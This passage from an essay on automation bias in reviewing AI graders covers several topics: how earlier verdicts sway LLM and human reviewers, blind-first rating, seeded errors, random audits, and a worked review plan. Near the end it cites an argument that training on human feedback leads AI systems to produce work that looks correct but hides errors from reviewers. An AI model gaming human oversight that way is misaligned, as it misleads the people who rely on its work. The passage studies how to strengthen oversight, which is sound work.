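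Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. These models are older than the best current graders, and the large differences between them make it hard to predict how a newer one would respond.

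The earlier score may not have caused the whole change, because the attempt number and the description of the text as a revision could also have contributed. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's most likely score dropped from 5 to somewhere in the 4s, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Evidence that someone had already rejected the text may have been enough to lower the score.

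A grader can reasonably take an earlier rejection into account, and the graders could not tell from the prompts that the scores were random. But a second grader that does this is no longer an independent check, even if its verdicts become more accurate.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on marketing messages from a real compliance system, which classified them as compliant, drifting or prohibited. On 222 messages that a smaller model had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time when it could not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could. They then showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels for messages the smaller model had labeled correctly. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 classified correctly without seeing a label, it switched to the wrong label for 17 (10.2%).

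A second grader can be useful even if it does not find the right answer, because its disagreement can alert a person to a possible error. GPT-4.1 disagreed with 76 of the 222 wrong labels when it could not see them, but with only 41 when it could. If every disagreement went to a person, showing GPT-4.1 the earlier labels would have reduced the number of wrong labels sent for review by almost half.

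Telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts had mixed results. With this warning, wrong labels no longer reduced GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the marketing messages. When the model scored a summary from 0 to 5, the warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score, and asking for step-by-step analysis made the effect larger. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is safer.

Even then, the second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Without seeing the smaller model's labels, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label on 66% of the 222 messages, although the two models came from different developers. Some messages may have been ambiguous, or the categories unclear, in which case a third model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

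## Which review procedures reduce the bias?

A review procedure can lead reviewers to reverse more wrong verdicts by helping them find evidence they would otherwise have missed, or only by making them more willing to reject the grader's verdicts. In a numerical example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), reviewers who reject 5% of sound items detect 21.5% of the errors. If the same reviewers reject 20% of sound items, they detect 50.6% of the errors, even though they are no better at checking.

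Signal detection theory separates the two explanations with a measure called sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

Here d is the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers reverse, f is the share of right verdicts they reverse, and z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who reverses verdicts at random. In Gan and Gan's example it is 0.86 both before and after the change. A remedy that gets reviewers to look for contrary evidence again should raise sensitivity, while general suspicion raises both d and f and leaves sensitivity about the same.

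### Rating before seeing the verdict

In a blind-first review, the reviewer records a rating, which the software locks before showing the grader's verdict. The reviewer can then comment or propose a change, but the first rating stays on record. This should help both reviewers who stop looking too early and those who discount what they find, because they can't rely on the verdict while they search and decide.

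*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure from the language-learning company Duolingo. The task was to label what a short text implies about its speaker, for instance that the person is an adult or a vegetarian. One trained annotator per language labeled the texts without access to the model's labels. A senior expert then audited random items and examined selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence for changing it.

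The project also shows the value of revealing the model's label afterward. Gao and colleagues compared the company's older, routine annotations with the final labels. When annotators had applied a label, it was right more than 90% of the time for eight of the nine labels, but they had often missed about half of the texts that deserved a label. The model caught some of these, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The team had chosen texts on which the model and the old labels disagreed, so annotators probably miss less in general.

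Evaluators of AI systems have begun to use similar procedures. *RITE* (2026) tests how shopping agents cope with faulty tools. Six university participants judged records of 100 agent runs, with three people on each. They first answered whether the agent had solved the task and whether it had noticed and checked an anomaly in the data. The software then locked their answers and revealed the automatic labels and rationales. Participants agreed with 84% of the labels for the first question and 89% for the second. Seeing the labels can inflate such agreement, but the locked answers are available for comparison.

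Even when reviewers can't see the automated scores, their disagreements with the labels need to be explained. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author audited 420 items with the automated scores hidden and disagreed with 42 of the labels. A separate pass showed that 35 of these disagreements came from software that had misread the text it was processing. Counting all 42 as labeling errors would have made the labels look much less accurate than they were.

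None of these projects had a comparison group that saw the labels from the start, so they show that blind-first review is practical but don't measure how much bias it removes. The best evidence for hiding verdicts is still the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which visible suggestions greatly inflated GPT-4's score. The main drawback is that blind labeling is slower. It took about 50% longer in the small check by Langner and colleagues.

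### Asking for an answer before showing advice

A related design also asks people to answer first, but lets them revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice, and only the final answer counts. The idea is that people who have already examined the evidence will notice when the advice contradicts it.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not noticeably slow people down.

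The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer made very little use of it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For findings on which radiologists normally agree, where the right answer is most reliable, answering first made them slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right.

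The table counts the AI's assessment as a verdict and compares sensitivity in this experiment with sensitivity in two experiments from earlier sections. Sensitivity depends on how hard the items were, so only differences within an experiment are meaningful.

| What people saw | Wrong verdicts rejected | Right verdicts rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, AI shown at once | 62% | 4% | 2.06 |
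| X-rays, own answer first | 66% | 6% | 1.97 |
| DeepMind fact-checking, no help | 62% | 29% | 0.85 |
| DeepMind fact-checking, quotations only | 64% | 21% | 1.18 |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 37% | 16% | 0.66 |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

Answering first seems to have made the radiologists more willing to reject the AI's assessments but no better at telling correct assessments from incorrect ones, although with 19 people the differences are uncertain. Quotations and debates did raise sensitivity.

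*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a somewhat better result from an experiment with untrained people. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

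When the AI was wrong, people who had to answer, click or wait before seeing its suggestion followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. They also picked the right ingredient more often (27% versus 8%). But people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so more than half of the harm remained. The three delaying designs did not differ significantly, which suggests that a pause to think may matter as much as a written answer.

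Overall accuracy was about the same with the delays (57%) as without them (56%). Together with the gain on wrong suggestions, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by two to three percentage points.

Both experiments come from outside AI evaluation. For a team that reviews a grader, the reviewer's first answer is more useful than the final one because it is a blind rating. The team should save it and use it to evaluate the grader, even if the reviewer changes their answer after seeing the grader's verdict.

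### Seeded errors with feedback

A team can deliberately insert wrong verdicts to measure how many of them reviewers catch and to remind reviewers that the grader makes mistakes. After each batch, the team shows reviewers which of these errors they missed. Dietz and colleagues suggest rewarding reviewers for the errors they find.

An early failure made people in the spacecraft simulation check more, and feedback taught people which language models to distrust. Such feedback therefore seems to restore some of the search for evidence, but those experiments did not involve graders. The *EduPanel* researchers inserted errors among a grader's scores, but only to measure the reviewers.

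Two recent projects that tested AI reviewers of scientific papers show how to make good seeded errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in experimental psychology papers. The first versions were so basic that the models found them at once. Better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice something important was missing. A team could do the same to an AI system's answer by removing a necessary warning and leaving the grader's passing verdict unchanged.

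*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a way to keep seeded errors sparse and varied. Each paper appears in one clean copy and three altered ones, and each altered copy contains four errors that range from subtle to blatant. The clean copies reveal false alarms. A team that seeds only wrong verdicts would miss false alarms and could mistake a reviewer who rejects everything for an excellent one.

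Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the errors themselves. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the error rate was 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. Even one lookup caught a third of the planted errors, so a short check was much better than none. The experiment involved no people, but telling human reviewers that a grader is "97% accurate" could easily have the same effect.

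Seeded errors require expert time, because someone has to establish the right verdict for each. Reviewers also spend time on the seeded items, which the team has to remove before it calculates the results.

### Accountability and incentives

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether professional pilots in a flight simulation would check their decisions more carefully if they expected to have to justify them. Imposing this accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

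The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been present. A team should therefore not rely on asking reviewers afterward what they checked. It could instead require them to select the relevant passage or message before they submit a label.

Research suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl et al., 2023) cites flight simulations in which people made fewer errors when they were responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions. It also cites work in which responsibility for the decision process improved performance but responsibility for the outcome did not. Holding reviewers responsible for how they check results may therefore work better than blaming them for a wrong final label, although neither approach has much support from experiments with graders.

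Bonuses for accuracy did not solve the problem of automation bias in the experiments on web research, fact-checking and emission figures. These tasks resemble reviewing a grader's results, so the experiments are better evidence on incentives than the older work on pilots.

### Warnings, training and checklists

Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether a simple warning helps. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard scored the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details. One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that such systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that the law made them responsible for the decision and that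 they would have to explain it.

The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, people who had read it opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. They did not choose significantly better applicants, though they rated their own decisions more highly. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five for each job, while the group with basic instructions averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices.

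The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group averaged more than four correct choices. People who checked more did choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 for the pages where the dashboard's errors were visible. The warning might therefore have improved decisions on a harder task, but the correlation might also exist because conscientious people both check more and choose better.

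Longer training has had mixed results. Skitka's lesson on omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors, and a "Verify" prompt had no effect. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use automated systems, but they base this on case studies of cars, aircraft and missile defense rather than on trials.

A checklist can direct attention to evidence that reviewers would otherwise skip. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote research questions for participants that worked much like a checklist, but they did not improve accuracy. A checklist written by someone who knows the grader's usual mistakes might do better. It would still not help reviewers who go through every step without taking in what they see, as some participants in the spacecraft simulation did.

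*Project Kaleidoscope* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller change to the interface. Its evaluation tool, from the Singapore government's technology agency, shows reviewers the labels that a first grader proposes. To reduce automation bias, reviewers have to choose a label from the rubric themselves instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This adds almost no work, but reviewers can still copy the label on the screen, and a pilot with eight testers did not measure whether the change reduces the bias. The tool then uses the reviewers' labels to decide which graders are reliable enough to score the rest, so any influence from the first grader carries over into that decision.

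### Auditing items that the grader did not flag

Most of these remedies affect only items that reach a reviewer. To address omission errors directly, people can do blind ratings of a random sample of the unflagged items.

The team should mix the sample of unflagged items with flagged ones and hide which is which. Otherwise, reviewers know the grader's verdict on each item before they read it. The sample should also be random, because a search for suspicious cases may find more errors but gives no sound estimate of how many remain.

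At least one large evaluation system has used regular audits of this kind for several years. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes a web search engine team whose trained assessors relabeled a sample of the model's recent labels every week. The team monitored how often the assessors disagreed with the model and investigated any change in that rate. Large changes were rare, and the investigations found in the model's favor as often as in the assessors'.

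The choice of sample limits what an audit can show. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a filter to pick out cybersecurity questions on which many models gave the same supposedly wrong answer, then had GPT-5.4 check whether the official answer was right. People reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46 (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 97%). All 50 came from questions the filter had picked out, so the review provides no information about faulty questions the filter missed.

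Perfect agreement in a small sample also does not rule out a substantial error rate. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a reviewer who could not see the existing labels judged 100 records of agents' actions and agreed with 76 of 78 labels in one group and all 22 in the other. If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 22 items, this is nearly 14%. An earlier reviewer had also discarded cases with doubtful labels, so the audit does not measure how often the original labels were wrong.

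Audits reveal omission errors that the team would otherwise never count, though they do not make anyone more vigilant, and they correct only the errors in the sample. Teams can also use audits without a theory of why reviewers fail, so audits are easier to adopt from other fields than remedies that depend on how people react.

### What if the grader is better than the reviewer?

The largest reviews of experiments support the objection that, in decisions about individual items, a person who is less accurate than the grader will do more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

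On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in an ordinary review of an AI grader.

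In one experiment in the analysis, an AI that detected fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time and people were right 55% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds in the same experiment, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time. Together they reached 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

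*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI that AI agents found and analyzed. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although few of the experiments had measured the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory.

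If a grader is clearly better than the available reviewers, letting them overrule it item by item will probably make the labels worse. But an audit is meant to find out how often the grader is wrong, and for that the auditor's independence matters more than high accuracy.

Take the grader that gives 100 wrong verdicts in 1,000, and an auditor who works blind and is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the grader is right. The auditor disagrees with 80 of the wrong verdicts and 180 of the right ones, or 26% in total. If the team knows the auditor's accuracy from a separate test, it can put d = .80 and f = .20 into the correction formula:

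e = (.26 − .20) / (.80 − .20) = .10

This is the grader's true error rate, 10%. Now suppose a second auditor is right 90% of the time but accepts half of the grader's wrong verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, this auditor disagrees with 50 of the 100 wrong ones and 50 of the 900 right ones, or 10% in total. A team that assumes the auditor's errors are independent of the grader's would use .90 for the share of wrong verdicts the auditor rejects (d) and .10 for the share of right ones (f). It would then calculate an error rate of zero, a much worse estimate than it would get from the first auditor, who is less accurate.

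Hiding the AI grader's verdict from human reviewers removes only one threat to their independence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI systems to produce research that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. If this is also true of the answers that a grader passes, an auditor who hasn't seen the verdict may still accept the same bad answers. In that case, tests that don't depend on how convincing an answer looks, such as running the code, can help more than another opinion.

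Auditors also have to stay skilled at working without AI. In Gan and Gan's model, a better automated checker gives an organization less reason to maintain that skill. In their example, the organization with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. Regular blind rating would give reviewers some of the practice they need.

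### A review plan for 1,000 answers

Suppose the grader passes 800 answers and fails 200, and 10% of the verdicts in each group are wrong. That makes 80 wrong passes and 20 wrong fails. The published pass rate would be 80%, but only 740 answers are good, so the true rate is 74%.

A reasonable plan is to rate a random quarter of each group blind, with the 200 passes and 50 fails shuffled into one queue. The 200 passes serve as the audit of unflagged items. If the raters are accurate, the team would expect to find about 20 wrong passes and 5 wrong fails. It could then report a corrected pass rate of 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 78%, which excludes the grader's 80%.

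The raters will make mistakes too. If they are wrong on 10% of items, independently of the grader, they will disagree with it on about 45 of the 250 answers, instead of the 25 expected if they made no mistakes. Another person should judge those 45 without knowing who gave which label, along with 25 answers on which the rater and the grader agreed. Including these 25 keeps that person from assuming that every item is disputed, and may reveal mistakes that the rater and the grader share. If each of the 320 blind ratings takes 50% longer than an ordinary review, together they take as long as about 480 ordinary reviews, less than half the work of reviewing all 1,000 answers with the grader's verdicts visible.

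A team that needs only the overall score can stop there. If each fail has consequences, such as blocking a product's release, people should also review the other 150 fails. The team could show these reviewers the verdicts and mix in 20 seeded wrong fails and 40 fails that the blind ratings confirmed. With both sets, the team can tell whether a reviewer is detecting errors or just rejecting more verdicts. People who rated the confirmed items blind should not review them again.

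The table shows the precision that different numbers of items provide, as approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Number of items | Share of wrong verdicts, if a blind audit finds 10% | Share of seeded errors caught, if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 23% | 28% to 72% |
| 50 | 2% to 18% | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 4% to 16% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 6% to 14% | 43% to 57% |
| 400 | 7% to 13% | 45% to 55% |

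Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many items. An audit of 200 passes puts the number of wrong passes between about 47 and 113, while an audit of 50 puts it between about 13 and 147. Twenty seeded errors are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely, but they can reveal a reviewer who has stopped checking. A reviewer who catches half of such errors on average would find five or fewer of the 20 only about 2% of the time. Adding many more seeded errors to a queue of 150 real items would make mistakes so common that reviewers would be more alert than usual.

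The plan leaves about 60 wrong passes among the 600 that nobody reads. That is acceptable when the goal is to estimate a corrected pass rate, but not when a few of the passed answers could be dangerous. If five of the 800 passed answers were dangerous, the audit would have about a 76% chance of including at least one, but would include only 1.25 on average. A team that has to find every dangerous answer needs to read all 800 passes.
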